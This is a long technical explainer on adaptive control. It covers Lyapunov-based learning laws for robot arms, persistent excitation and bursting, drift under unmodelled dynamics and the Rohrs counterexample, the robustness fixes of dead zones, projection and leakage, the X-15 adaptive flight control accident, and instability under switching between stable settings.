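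This use of physics also avoids the need to measure the joints' acceleration or invert an estimated inertia matrix. Earlier adaptive methods had to do one or the other, as *A Differential-Cascaded Approach for Adaptive Control of Robot Manipulators* points out. Acceleration signals are usually noisy, and the estimated matrix can become impossible to invert.

In Slotine and Li's simulation, a two-joint arm started with all four parameters set to zero and swung its joints through 60 and 90 degrees once a second. Tracking errors fell below half a degree within the first half second. Slotine and Li (1988), in *Adaptive manipulator control*, had already tested the controller on a fast two-joint robot, where adapting the parameter estimates also took about half a second.

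The same law can handle an unknown load, because a firmly gripped object is in effect part of the last link and adds at most ten parameters. But θ* jumps each time the robot picks up or puts down an object, and V jumps with it. Convergence then has to start again from the new value of V, so the theorem applies separately to each period between load changes.

### Linear in the parameters

The arm proof assumes that the unknown torque can be written as Yθ*, where Y is a known matrix and θ* is a list of unknown constants. Such a model is linear in the parameters, even if it is nonlinear in the motion. *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinearly Parameterized Adaptive Control and Prediction* (2019) calls this the classic setting for adaptive control. The torque error is then Y times the parameter error, so the learning rule can use Y to cancel the torque error without knowing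 θ*.

Suppose instead that a controller has to cancel a force sin(ωx) with unknown ω. If the true ω is 1 and x is 1, the force is 0.84. An estimate of 2 gives 0.91, which is too large, and 3 gives 0.14, which is too small. Both estimates are too high, but their force errors have opposite signs, so the sign of the error does not indicate whether to raise or lower the estimate.

For rigid robot arms, a change of variables makes the torques linear in the unknowns. If the second link has mass m, moment of inertia I and a centre of mass at distance l from its joint, the torques depend on l² and so are not linear in l. They are linear in m, ml and I + ml², which the controller can learn as if they were separate unknowns. For a two-joint arm, four such combinations replace six physical quantities. The controller needs only these four, though they are not enough to determine all six quantities.

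The change of variables is optional. *Parameter Estimation of Nonlinearly Parameterized Regressions without Overparameterization nor Persistent Excitation* (2019) estimates an arm's lengths and masses directly. In simulation, its method tracked and estimated better than the standard scheme, but the initial guesses affected how informative its signals were, in a way that was hard to predict.

Some effects have no convenient change of variables. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) lists friction that sticks and then slips, play in the gears, and loads that change how the joints affect one another. Designers can approximate such effects by adding more terms to Y, or add corrections for the worst case, which reduces performance somewhat. They can also use a neural network, but most of its weights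 are inside nonlinear functions, as ω is in the sine. The proof for Matsuno and Cheah's deep-network controller still uses a V with a squared-error term for every weight, but it requires a more elaborate learning rule.

### What the theorem guarantees

When its premises hold, the theorem guarantees that all signals stay bounded and the tracking error goes to zero, for any initial conditions and any constant values of the unknowns. Liberzon contrasts this with robust control, which usually handles only a small, bounded range of uncertainty.

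The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its standard proof does not support Cirrincione and Fagiolini's description of Slotine and Li's law as "exponentially convergent". Exponential convergence would follow if dV/dt were at most some negative multiple of V, but no such multiple exists because V includes the parameter error and dV/dt does not. Slotine and Li prove exponential convergence for a modified version that also learns from errors in predicting the torque, but only when the desired motion is varied enough.

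The theorem also doesn't give a useful limit on the transient. In the forearm example, with a = 1, γ = 1 and k(0) = 0, a lean of only 0.001 grows to 1 over about 7.6 units of time before the gain is large enough to stop it. V does bound the peak, but computing that bound requires knowing how wrong the initial gain is, which the designer doesn't know.

Faster learning lowers the peak lean but raises the final gain. Starting from a lean of 1, γ = 0.01 gives a peak of 10.05 and a final gain of 2.00, while γ = 100 gives a peak of 1.005 and a final gain of 11.05. By the theorem alone, both settings are equally good. But Slotine and Li warn that on a real machine, fast learning makes the parameters oscillate and can excite behaviour the model leaves out.

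The theorem also does not guarantee robustness. In every version above, dV/dt depends only on the tracking error. When that error is zero, V stays constant whatever the parameter values, so if sensor noise moves the parameters, nothing pulls them back.

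## Why a well-behaved system gives poor data to learn from

A learning controller corrects its parameters from its errors, and a wrong parameter causes an error only if the machine moves in a way that depends on that parameter. For example, driving at a steady speed on a flat road reveals nothing about a car's brakes. Persistent excitation means that a machine's signals vary enough to reveal every unknown parameter. Good control tends to reduce this variation because it usually aims to keep the machine steady.

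### What the condition requires

Take a motor whose speed y obeys dy/dt = −cy + bu, where u is the command, b the motor's strength and c the drag. The designer knows neither b nor c. The right-hand side equals φᵀθ, with signals φ = (u, −y) and parameters θ = (b, c). The signals are persistently exciting if there are numbers T > 0 and α > 0 such that

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T, for every t ≥ 0.

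This matrix inequality means that any parameter error of length 1, whichever combination of parameters is wrong, causes squared prediction errors that add up to at least α in every window of length T.

If the motor runs at constant speed under a constant command, the integral is

T × [ u²  −uy ; −uy  y² ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The determinant is u²y² − u²y² = 0, so the matrix is singular, and no positive α exists however long the window is. If the estimates of b and c are too high by amounts proportional to y and u, the two mistakes cancel and the prediction is perfect.

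A sine-wave command is more informative than a constant one because the plant's response has both a size and a delay, which together can determine two unknowns. This is why both gains converged in Slotine and Li's simulation with a sine wave but not with a constant command. Six unknowns need three frequencies. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) simulates a plant with six unknowns driven by only two sine waves, and the estimates never reach the true values. The prediction error cannot be used to detect this failure, because with the paper's noise-free estimator it shrinks to zero whether or not the estimates are correct.

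The condition must hold for every t, with the same window length T throughout. *On Regular Regressors in Adaptive Control* (Mejia Uzeda and Broucke, 2025) describes a signal that switches on and off for stretches of 2, 4, 8, 16 units of time and so on. Its off periods eventually exceed any fixed T, so it is not persistently exciting. A second signal that is on only when the first is off also fails, yet the two add up to a constant, which is persistently exciting for one parameter. A robot that rests every night could meet the condition with a window of a little over a day, but not if its idle periods keep getting longer.

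Persistent excitation drives the parameter estimates toward their true values, which the standard stability proof does not guarantee. According to *Robust Hybrid Finite-Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation* (2026), the classical gradient rule converges exponentially if and only if the excitation is persistent.

### Calm, then a burst

In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), Brian Anderson showed that several well-known estimation methods can make a quiet system burst into large swings, which then die down. His explanation can be worked through with the motor. Suppose the designer wants the speed to approach a set value r according to dy/dt = −5(y − r). With estimates b̂ and ĉ in place of the unknown b and c, the command that should achieve this is

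u = [ĉy − 5(y − r)]/b̂.

Once the motor is at its set speed, y and u are constant and the data determine only the ratio b/c. Doubling both estimates changes no prediction. The pair (b̂, ĉ) can therefore slide along a line, and small sensor errors are enough to move it. If b = c = 1, the line is ĉ = b̂, and substituting the command into the plant gives

dy/dt = −(5/b̂)(y − r).

The factor −5/b̂ is the closed-loop pole, the rate per second at which a deviation grows if the factor is positive or shrinks if it is negative. At b̂ = 1 it is −5, as intended. At b̂ = 0.5 it is −10, and the speed still stays exactly at its set value. At b̂ = −0.1 it is +50, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in 0.14 seconds. If b̂ starts at 1 and sensor errors lower it by 0.01 an hour, the system stays stable for about four days. A digital controller that updates its command 100 times a second becomes unstable slightly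 earlier, once b̂ falls below about 0.025.

During the burst, speed and command swing widely and no longer keep a fixed ratio, so the matrix stops being singular and the estimates return towards 1. The motor then settles, its signals vary little, and the estimates can start to slide again. A designer who knows that b is positive can stop b̂ from crossing zero, but the estimates can still slide along the rest of the line.

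Better sensors don't necessarily make the bursts smaller. Tsakalis (1997) proved this in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* for a wide class of estimators, essentially those that would find the right answer given good data. Suppose an output should equal θw, where the true θ is 1 and the signal w is only 0.01. A disturbance of 0.04 raises the measured output to 0.05, which is what θ = 5 would produce, so the estimator settles on 5. If w later rises to 10, the prediction is wrong by 40. A disturbance a tenth as large can cause the same error when w starts at 0.001. The size of the worst burst depends mainly on how large the signal becomes and how far the estimate can drift from the true value.

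Tsakalis also simulated a controller that repeatedly received a weak command for 85 units of time and then a stronger one for 15. During the weak phases, a disturbance of at most 0.5 moved the estimates to values that would make the loop unstable even without the disturbance. A large burst followed each time the command grew stronger.

### Adding movement, or stopping in time

A controller needs varied signals to learn, but successful control removes the variation. The controller keeps updating its parameters anyway, and it evaluates them using only current data. A robot arm that follows a varied path may avoid the problem because its task already supplies enough movement. Otherwise, the designer has to remove one of the conditions that cause the problem, and each choice has a drawback.

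To estimate the parameters again, the controller can probe the system by adding a small extra signal to its command, such as a sine wave or random noise. The information gained grows with the square of the probe's size, so halving the probe makes learning take roughly four times as long. The probe also worsens tracking, uses energy, and can be unpleasant for anyone in contact with the machine. In the earlier example of a gripper pressing on a hand with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, moving the target back and forth by 5 millimetres would raise and lower the force by 10 newtons in every cycle.

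Reducing the probe as the prediction error falls is tempting but unreliable, because the error can vanish while the parameters are still wrong. Oveissi and Goel instead tie the probe's size σ to p, the estimator's own measure of its remaining uncertainty:

σ = σ₀(p/p₀)^β, with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.8, σ has fallen to about 2.5 per cent of its initial value by the time p has fallen to 1 per cent of its own, so the probe fades more slowly than the uncertainty. Oveissi and Goel prove that σ goes to zero while the estimates converge to the true values, provided the plant is linear, is stable without control, and has constant parameters and noise-free measurements. In their estimator p can never rise, so the probe would not restart if the plant changed. Older schemes keep a small permanent probe partly for that reason.

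Halting adaptation gives up constant updating. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested halting on a half-metre strip of aluminium clamped in a vice. One shaker near the clamp vibrated the strip 20 times a second, and a controller with 30 adjustable coefficients drove a second shaker near the middle to cancel the motion. With learning always on, the controller suppressed the vibration at the tip, then kept changing its coefficients until performance deteriorated. With halting allowed, the controller froze its coefficients whenever a running average of the vibration fell below 0.05 millimetres, and the improvement lasted.

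This is good evidence that drift happens in hardware and that a simple switch can prevent it, although Paredes Salazar and Goel leave a proof of boundedness to future work. The switch lets learning resume if the vibration rises above the threshold again, but some changes in a plant cause no visible error. If the motor's strength and drag both fell by half, its speed would stay the same. Nothing would trigger learning again until somebody changed the set speed and the motor responded half as fast as expected. Tsakalis describes estimators as "blind" to such changes, and freezing the parameters does not fix this.

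### Learning less

A designer can also reduce the number of unknowns. If the designer fixes ĉ at 2 when the true drag is 1, constant-speed data will bring b̂ to 2 and hold it there. The pole is then −2.5, so the motor responds more slowly than intended, but b̂ no longer drifts.

With too few parameters, though, the estimator has to blame the ones it has for everything else. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, analyses a plant with one unknown coefficient θ₀ and a constant push a that the model omits:

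y(t + 1) = θ₀y(t) + a + u(t),  u(t) = −θ̂(t)y(t) + y₀.

The output can settle exactly at its target y₀ while the estimate is wrong by a/y₀. In one of his cases θ₀ is 1.5, a is 0.9 and y₀ is 1, so θ̂ settles at 2.4. If θ̂ stayed fixed there, each step would multiply a deviation by −0.9, which is barely stable. With the same θ₀ and y₀ but a above about 0.95, the resting point is unstable, and bursts can follow. During a burst the output is large, so a matters less by comparison, and the estimate improves until the system calms down. The signal is persistently exciting here, because a constant non-zero output is enough for one parameter, but excitation doesn't protect a controller whose model is wrong.

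Åström describes a separate mechanism of failure that doesn't depend on a resting point. Sensor noise passes through the learning rule into the controller's coefficients and makes them fluctuate, so a loop that is stable on average can still burst at random. In his simplest example, strong enough fluctuations make the output's variance infinite.

Recent methods let the data determine how much to learn. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of signals φ = (sin t, −sin t), which determine the difference between two parameters but not their sum. Its algorithm identifies the directions that the signals excite and converges exponentially in them. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) gives a related result for a controller, in which the unexcited part of the parameter error stays unchanged. For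 the motor at constant speed, starting estimates of b̂ = 0.6 and ĉ = 1 would both move to 0.8 and stay there. However, Cao and colleagues define unexcited directions as those with no signal at all, and the measured speed of a real motor always contains some noise.

For some purposes the true values don't matter. *Physics-based Online Adaptive Koopman Model Predictive Attitude Control for Combined Spacecraft* (2026) describes a controller whose model only has to be accurate enough for the current manoeuvre. Its learned correction weakens as the spacecraft settles. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) contains a proof that, under its assumptions, the estimates settle at some fixed point without any excitation, though probably not at the true one. This means the estimates can't drift forever, which may matter more for a controller than their accuracy.

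### Remembering livelier moments

Most machines move in varied ways at some point, if only when they start up. Concurrent learning stores data from such moments and keeps training on it alongside current data. Chowdhary's *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* develops the method and tests it in flight on unmanned aircraft.

For the motor, two stored points are enough to determine b and c. At start-up with r = 1 and correct estimates, y = 0, u = 5 and dy/dt = 5, which gives b = 1. At the set speed, y = u = 1 and dy/dt = 0, which gives b = c. If both estimates later drifted to 0.5, they would still fit the current data perfectly, but they would predict dy/dt = 2.5 for the stored start-up point instead of 5. That error corrects the estimates even while the motor's speed is constant.

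In *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning*, Chowdhary and Johnson state the general requirement as a rank condition: the stored signals must include as many linearly independent vectors as there are unknowns. When the model has the right form, this guarantees that both the tracking error and the parameter estimates converge exponentially. A controller can check this condition while running because it concerns a finite set of past data, unlike persistent excitation, which also depends on future signals.

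The choice of stored points affects how fast the controller learns. Chowdhary and Johnson simulated wing rock, a rolling oscillation of agile aircraft, with six unknown coefficients. Without stored data, the coefficient estimates stopped at wrong values once the aircraft was level. The speed of learning from stored data depends on the data's smallest singular value, which measures coverage in the least-covered direction. After 40 seconds, this value was 0.0265 when the controller kept the first sufficiently distinct points and 0.0980 when it replaced the oldest points. It was 0.3519 when the controller accepted a new point only if doing so raised the value, and in that run the estimates converged within 20 seconds.

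The stored points must include the rate of change of the state, which few robots measure directly. Estimating it from noisy readings introduces errors that the controller keeps in memory. *Integral Concurrent Learning* (2015) avoids this by integrating over short windows. For the motor, the change in speed during a window must equal b times the integral of u minus c times the integral of y, so the controller needs no derivative. Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues (2017), in *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators*, keep the derivative estimates but discard data that may be wrong because the estimator had not yet settled. If the excitation lasts only for a finite time, their method guarantees that the errors become small and stay bounded, but not that they vanish.

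Stored data can also become out of date. If the motor's strength fell from 1 to 0.5, the stored start-up data would keep pulling b̂ towards 1. The same problem arises whenever a robot arm picks something up. *Concurrent learning adaptive control with directional forgetting* (Lee, Shin and Tsourdos, 2019) addresses it with an algorithm that forgets selectively by direction, so that the controller can follow changing parameters.

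In the newest work, Wang, Baldi and van Waarde (2026) study how little the data need to contain. Their method, in *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence*, combines recorded and live data to make a linear plant follow a reference model. Roughly, each combination of state and rate of change that the reference model could produce must be a weighted sum of recorded ones. If this holds and there is no noise, the controller's gains converge to values that make the plant match the model, even if the data could not identify the plant uniquely. For instance, if two motors on one joint have always pushed equally, nobody can tell from the data how strong each one is, but a controller can keep pushing with both equally.

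With noise, the gains still converge, but only to approximate values, and Wang and colleagues stress that these values may make the loop unstable. They derive a necessary and sufficient condition on the signal-to-noise ratio to guarantee a stable limit. The result applies to linear plants with constant parameters, where the controller can measure the full state.

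## Disturbances and dynamics that the model leaves out

The stability proof for the forearm assumes that nothing pushes on the arm and that the motor responds at once. Suppose instead that someone rests a hand on it with a steady push d:

dx/dt = ax − kx + d,  dk/dt = γx².

Let a, γ and d all be 1. Once k is above 1, the lean settles near 1/(k − 1), where the motor balances gravity and the push together. The lean is never quite zero, so the learning rule keeps raising k:

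dk/dt ≈ 1/(k − 1)²,  which gives  k ≈ 1 + ∛(3t).

The gain k passes 5 after about 21 seconds and 10 after about four minutes, and it never stops rising, while the lean keeps shrinking. A push that alternates in direction also makes k drift, because x² is positive whichever way the arm leans. A sensor with a constant error makes k drift too.

With a perfect motor this drift does no harm. To make the motor less perfect, let its command pass through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, for instance one in the motor's circuit and one in a filter. With k frozen, the loop's motions then grow or decay as e^(st), where s solves

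0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0.

They all decay only if k − 1 is positive and 0.01(k − 1) is less than 0.19 × 0.8, so k must lie between 1 and 16.2. The drift carries k to 16.2 after about 1,170 seconds, or 20 minutes, when the lean is down to 0.07. The arm then starts to swing about 1.4 times a second. The swings increase x², which makes k rise faster, and the learning rule cannot lower k.

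The time this takes is proportional to 1/d². With a push of 0.1, it would take about 32 hours, so a full day of testing would not reveal the problem.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Around 1980, theorists had just proved that several adaptive controllers were globally stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that small departures from the assumptions could make such controllers unstable. Their designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), which is shorthand for dy/dt = −y + 2u. The real plant is

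2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor is a pair of hidden poles, well damped and about fifteen times as fast as the part the designer knows about. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). In the earlier notation for model reference control, the controller is u = −ky + lr, with k starting at 0.65, l at 1.14, and both learning rates equal to 1. These starting values are harmless, since with frozen gains the real loop would be stable for any k from zero up to about 17.

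The simulations differed only in the command r and in a disturbance added to the measured output.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, k drifts, unstable within 560 seconds |
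| 0 | 3, constant | output settles for a long time, k drifts, unstable within 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant responds exactly half a cycle late. The learning rule is designed for plants in which a larger l moves the output towards the command. At this frequency, a larger l moves the output further the wrong way, so the error grows and the rule raises l again. In the first run, the oscillation and the gains grew steadily for a while and then very suddenly. The sudden growth began at gains that would still have kept the system stable if they had been frozen.

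The run at 8 radians per second survived because the gains had somewhere stable to go. Ignoring the small constant part of the command, one can set the plant's response at frequency ω equal to the model's and solve for the gains:

l = 3(259 − ω²)/458,  k = l + (31ω² − 229)/458.

At 8 radians per second this gives l = 1.3 and k = 5.1, well inside the stable range. At 16.1 radians per second it gives l = 0 and k = 17, at the edge of stability.

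The last two runs in the table show the same drift as the forearm. When the command is constant, the measured output and the error contain the same disturbance. The rule for k multiplies them, and the square of a disturbance averages to a positive number, so k keeps rising. With the constant disturbance of 3, the error is 3/(1 + 2k), so dk/dt = 9/(1 + 2k)² and k passes 17 after about 800 seconds. This agrees with the simulation, where the oscillation took some time after that to become visible. Rohrs and colleagues found that none of the algorithms they analysed could counter this drift when the command was constant, at any frequency they tried.

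The first version of the paper, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), made the problem look more urgent by reporting rapid instability from disturbances of a few millionths. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic found errors in the simulations, and *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) replaced those simulations with runs using the much larger disturbances above. Rohrs and colleagues still wrote that the parameters will drift to instability however small the disturbance is. This is correct for these equations, but a constant disturbance of 3 millionths would take about 25 million years to cause instability.

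### Infinite gain and positive realness

Rohrs and colleagues trace both kinds of instability to the adaptation step. It multiplies the error by a signal w, integrates the product to get a gain, and multiplies that gain by w again to get part of the motor command. Let

w = B + C sin ωt  and  error = E sin ωt.

The product of the two averages EC/2, so the gain grows as ECt/2. If E is 0.01 and C is 1, the gain moves by 5 in 1,000 seconds, although the error never exceeds 0.01. The step's output then contains a sine wave of size EC²t/2. Over a long enough run, the ratio of the output's size to the input's exceeds any fixed number, so the step does not have finite gain as defined earlier. "Infinite gain" here refers to this unbounded ratio, and the output is still finite at every moment.

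A loop with infinite gain can still be stable. Most industrial controllers contain an integrator, which has infinite gain too. The stability proofs rely on the timing of the response instead of its size. The adaptation step is passive, meaning that the integral of its input times its output can never fall below a fixed negative number. If the rest of the loop is strictly positive real, the combination is stable whatever the gain. Roughly, strictly positive real means that the response to a sine wave of any frequency is less than a quarter of a cycle early or late. The reference model 3/(s + 3) meets this condition.

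The stability proofs assume that the designer knows the machine's relative degree exactly. This assumption does not hold at every frequency for any physical machine, because the model always leaves out some flexing or delay. Rohrs and colleagues call it restrictive and unrealistic, and nobody seems to have contradicted them on that point.

### The replies

In a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström disagreed with their diagnosis. He argued that infinite gain does not fully explain the problem and that the main trouble is the constant command, which carries too little information to determine both gains. With r = 2, any pair of gains on the line l = k + 0.5 gives the right steady output. The starting gains lie almost exactly on that line, and a disturbance pushes them along it until k is too large for the hidden poles. With a sine wave as the command, only one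 pair of gains gives the right output. Åström concluded that the hidden poles then cause no difficulty if the sine wave is slow enough and strong enough.

Brian Anderson, who had analysed bursting, came to a similar view. Positive realness is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a plant that lacks it may still be safe to control adaptively. On this view, some of the runs are cases of bursting, and the run at 16.1 radians per second has a command concentrated at frequencies where the designer's model is wrong.

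A precise condition soon replaced positive realness for slow learning. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, consider a plant that is stable with its parameters frozen and a periodic signal that is persistently exciting. For a single parameter, slow learning is stable if

Σ (power of the signal at ω) × Re H(jω) > 0,

summed over all the frequencies in the signal, and unstable if the sum is negative. Re H(jω) is the part of the loop's response that is in step with the signal, and it is negative when the response is more than a quarter of a cycle late.

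The destabilising command shows how this works. Suppose only l is learning, k stays at 0.65, and the response is scaled so that a constant signal gives 1. The constant part of the command, 0.3, contributes 0.3² = 0.09. The sine wave has a power of 1.71 and an in-step response of −0.07, so it contributes −0.12. The sum is negative, so l diverges however slowly it learns. A constant part of 0.4 would make the sum positive.

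Kokotovic and colleagues point out that this slow instability has no counterpart in loops with fixed parameters. They suggest filtering the signals to reduce the harmful frequencies, weighting each term of the sum without changing its sign. This differs from filtering the error, which Rohrs and colleagues had rejected because the filter's lag lowers the dangerous frequency. The criterion also assumes that the signal does not depend on the state or the parameters, so in adaptive control it holds only near a motion that is already known, which is a limit that matters for robots.

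In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the algorithms could not be "considered as serious practical alternatives" to other methods. They narrowed this claim during the dispute, and by 1985 they were recommending the algorithms only where a backup controller or some other safety net can guarantee stability. They also accepted that varied commands may help, as part of "a delicate engineering tradeoff". The stability of a learning loop, unlike that of a frozen linear loop, depends on the commands and disturbances, and the designer can choose only the commands.

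### Dead zones, projection and leakage

Engineers can also change the learning rule in three standard ways. The forearm under a steady push of 1, with its limit of 16.2, illustrates the drawbacks of each.

A dead zone stops learning while the error is small. If k changes only when the lean exceeds 0.25, the drift stops at k = 5 and the arm stays at a lean of 0.25. This works for pushes up to about 3.8. With a push of 5, k would have to reach 21 before the lean fell below 0.25, and the loop becomes unstable before that. The designer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance. The controller also never corrects an error smaller than the dead zone. Paredes Salazar and Goel's switch for the vibrating strip works on the same principle, freezing the coefficients below a set level of vibration.

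Projection keeps the parameters inside a range the designer chooses in advance. If k may not exceed 10, it still drifts up to 10 in about four minutes, then stays there, with a lean of 0.11. The range is hard to choose. If a heavier load in the hand raises a from 1 to 3, the gains that stabilise the arm run from 3 to 9.8, and the cap of 10 is no longer safe. A cap of 9 would be safe for both loads. For a neural network with thousands of weights, nobody knows the safe range in this way. Even a rough cap would be an improvement for the OLIVE exoskeleton, whose learned matrices have none.

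Leakage, also known as σ-modification, makes the parameter decay continually towards zero:

dk/dt = x² − σk.

With σ = 0.01, the push and the leak balance where k(k − 1)² = 100, so k settles near 5.3 and the lean near 0.23. The Lyapunov function from the forearm proof shows that k must stay bounded. Its rate of change now satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −(k* − a)x²/2 − σ(k − k*)²/2 + d²/[2(k* − a)] + σk*²/2.

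The first two terms grow with the errors and the last two are constant, so V must fall whenever it is large. For k* = 2, the inequality implies that k eventually stays below about 12.2. This bound is loose, but the original rule has none. Both the inequality and the original proof assume that the motor has no lag.

Leakage causes problems when no disturbance acts on the arm. The gain then decays until it can no longer hold the arm up, and the only balance left is at k = 1 with a lean of 0.1, whereas the original rule would have brought the lean to zero. The arm also leans much further than this before it settles. After a first lean of 1 from k = 0, with no noise or motor lag, it stands upright for about three and a half minutes while k leaks away, then leans to about 0.7 before learning corrects it. Later leans are smaller. A common compromise is to switch the leak on only when the gain exceeds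 some level, but then the designer again needs to know a safe range, as with projection.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane released in flight from a B-52. Its flights lasted about 12 minutes on average and reached up to six times the speed of sound, and some climbed above most of the atmosphere. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability. A gain changer measured the oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size. The system didn't need data on how effective the tail surfaces were, which varied enormously between thin and thick air.

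This is a different method from the Lyapunov-based rules above, and it had no stability proof. It was vulnerable in a similar way, however, because other things could affect the signal from which it learned. NASA lists several:

- Play in the mechanical linkages hid small movements. When little was moving, the gain drifted above its critical value, and the controls shook once something moved.
- Turbulence, the pilot's own commands and electrical noise looked like oscillation to the gain changer, which lowered the gain when the pilot needed it.
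- Large, slow commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose too high.
- The hydraulic actuators could move the tail surfaces at only 26 degrees per second. Beyond that speed the surfaces lagged behind their commands.

The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no control over roll. On two flights, this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll. NASA still judged the adaptive aircraft better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere, mainly because it damped oscillations earlier on the way back.

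On 15 November 1967, the adaptive X-15 aircraft broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The adaptive system was one of several causes, and its clearest contribution came late in the accident.

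First, an electrical disturbance during powered flight distracted Adams, degraded the control system and increased his workload. The aircraft's heading then drifted, and he did not correct it. The accident board attributed this to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Ground controllers could not warn him because they had no display of the heading. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, give more weight to the equipment. They argue that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and that oversights in the design of the cockpit interface contributed.

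At about 70 kilometres and nearly five times the speed of sound, the aircraft went into a spin. Adams recovered from it at about 36 kilometres, upside down and diving. He could in principle still have rolled upright and pulled out, but the control system began a violent, self-sustaining pitch oscillation. NASA attributes the loss of control at this stage to saturation in one axis, which removed control in the other, so the motions left over from the spin continued until the forces exceeded the structure's strength. This is hard to reconcile with Åström's recollection that the logic did not raise the gain fast enough, because the gain was too high and needed to come down as the air thickened.

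In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour on that flight in simulation, using a full nonlinear model of its motion and a detailed model of the MH-96. They then proposed a replacement controller that they call provably correct. Any such proof has to include the speed limit of the actuators and the tail surfaces shared between pitch and roll, because control was lost through those features. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) returned to the case in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, as interest in hypersonic vehicles revived.

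NASA also rated the system's reliability as excellent. Its models predicted 200 hours between failures, compared with 100 for the fixed-gain system, and in 65 flights only two persistent failures affected performance. Those flights totaled roughly 13 hours of free flight. These figures count component failures, but a gain changer with every component working could still drive the gain past its critical value.

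## How fast, and in how large steps, a controller may change

A careful designer who limits the parameters by projection will pick a range in which every setting is stable when held fixed. Moving between those settings can still make the system unstable, as the spring that switched between two stiffnesses showed when friction was slight. Two settings simple enough to work out exactly show how severe the instability can be and how slow the changes must be to prevent it.

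### Stable settings, unstable switching

Suppose the state has two components, and the controller can choose between dx/dt = Ax and dx/dt = Bx, where

A = [ −0.1  1 ; −10  −0.1 ]  and  B = [ −0.1  10 ; −1  −0.1 ].

With either matrix alone, the state spirals in to zero, circling once every two seconds and shrinking by about a tenth each second. The spirals are long ovals, stretched vertically under A and horizontally under B. Under A, the state (1, 0) reaches (0, −3.0) after a quarter turn and would return to (−0.9, 0) after another. If the controller switches to B at (0, −3.0), the state reaches (−9.1, 0) instead. Two more switches take it to (0, 27) and then (82, 0). Switching every quarter turn multiplies the state by about 3 each half second, so after ten seconds it is 3.7 billion times as large. TU Delft's lecture slides *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems* use the same pair of matrices,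 sped up tenfold.

Checking the settings between A and B would not reveal the problem, because every weighted average of the two is also stable. Testing repeating patterns of switches is not enough either. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) concerns systems that converge under every periodic pattern but are not stable under arbitrary switching.

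Switching can also stabilise a system. If +0.1 replaces −0.1 in both matrices, each setting alone is unstable. But if the controller also swaps where it uses A and B, the state shrinks to a third of its size every half second. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, lists the search for such stabilising patterns among the main problems of the field. Stability of the frozen settings is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for stability of the changing system.

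The problem can be seen with Lyapunov functions. Under A, V_A = 10x₁² + x₂² falls steadily, and under B, V_B = x₁² + 10x₂² also falls steadily. Each is a good measure of energy for its own setting. But at (0, −3.0), V_B is ten times V_A, so switching to B raises the energy tenfold, and the system loses only a tenth of that energy in the half second before the next switch.

If one Lyapunov function decreases under every setting, no switch can add energy. According to TU Delft, a system is uniformly asymptotically stable under arbitrary switching exactly when all its settings share such a function. For linear settings, a shared function exists if every pair of matrices commutes, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

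A common Lyapunov function is generally difficult to find. Designers usually look for a quadratic one, like V_A, because a computer can search for those efficiently. The slides include two matrices that are stable under arbitrary switching but share no quadratic Lyapunov function, so a failed search doesn't prove that switching is dangerous. Shorten and colleagues note that deciding whether a switched system is stable is, in general, computationally intractable or even undecidable.

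### The MIT rule and the size of the command

A parameter that changes smoothly can cause the same kind of trouble, and the MIT rule is the classic case. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, Anderson (2005) lists the rule's "unpredictable failure" among the deficiencies he sets out to explain. A second-order plant is enough to show how the failure depends on the command signal.

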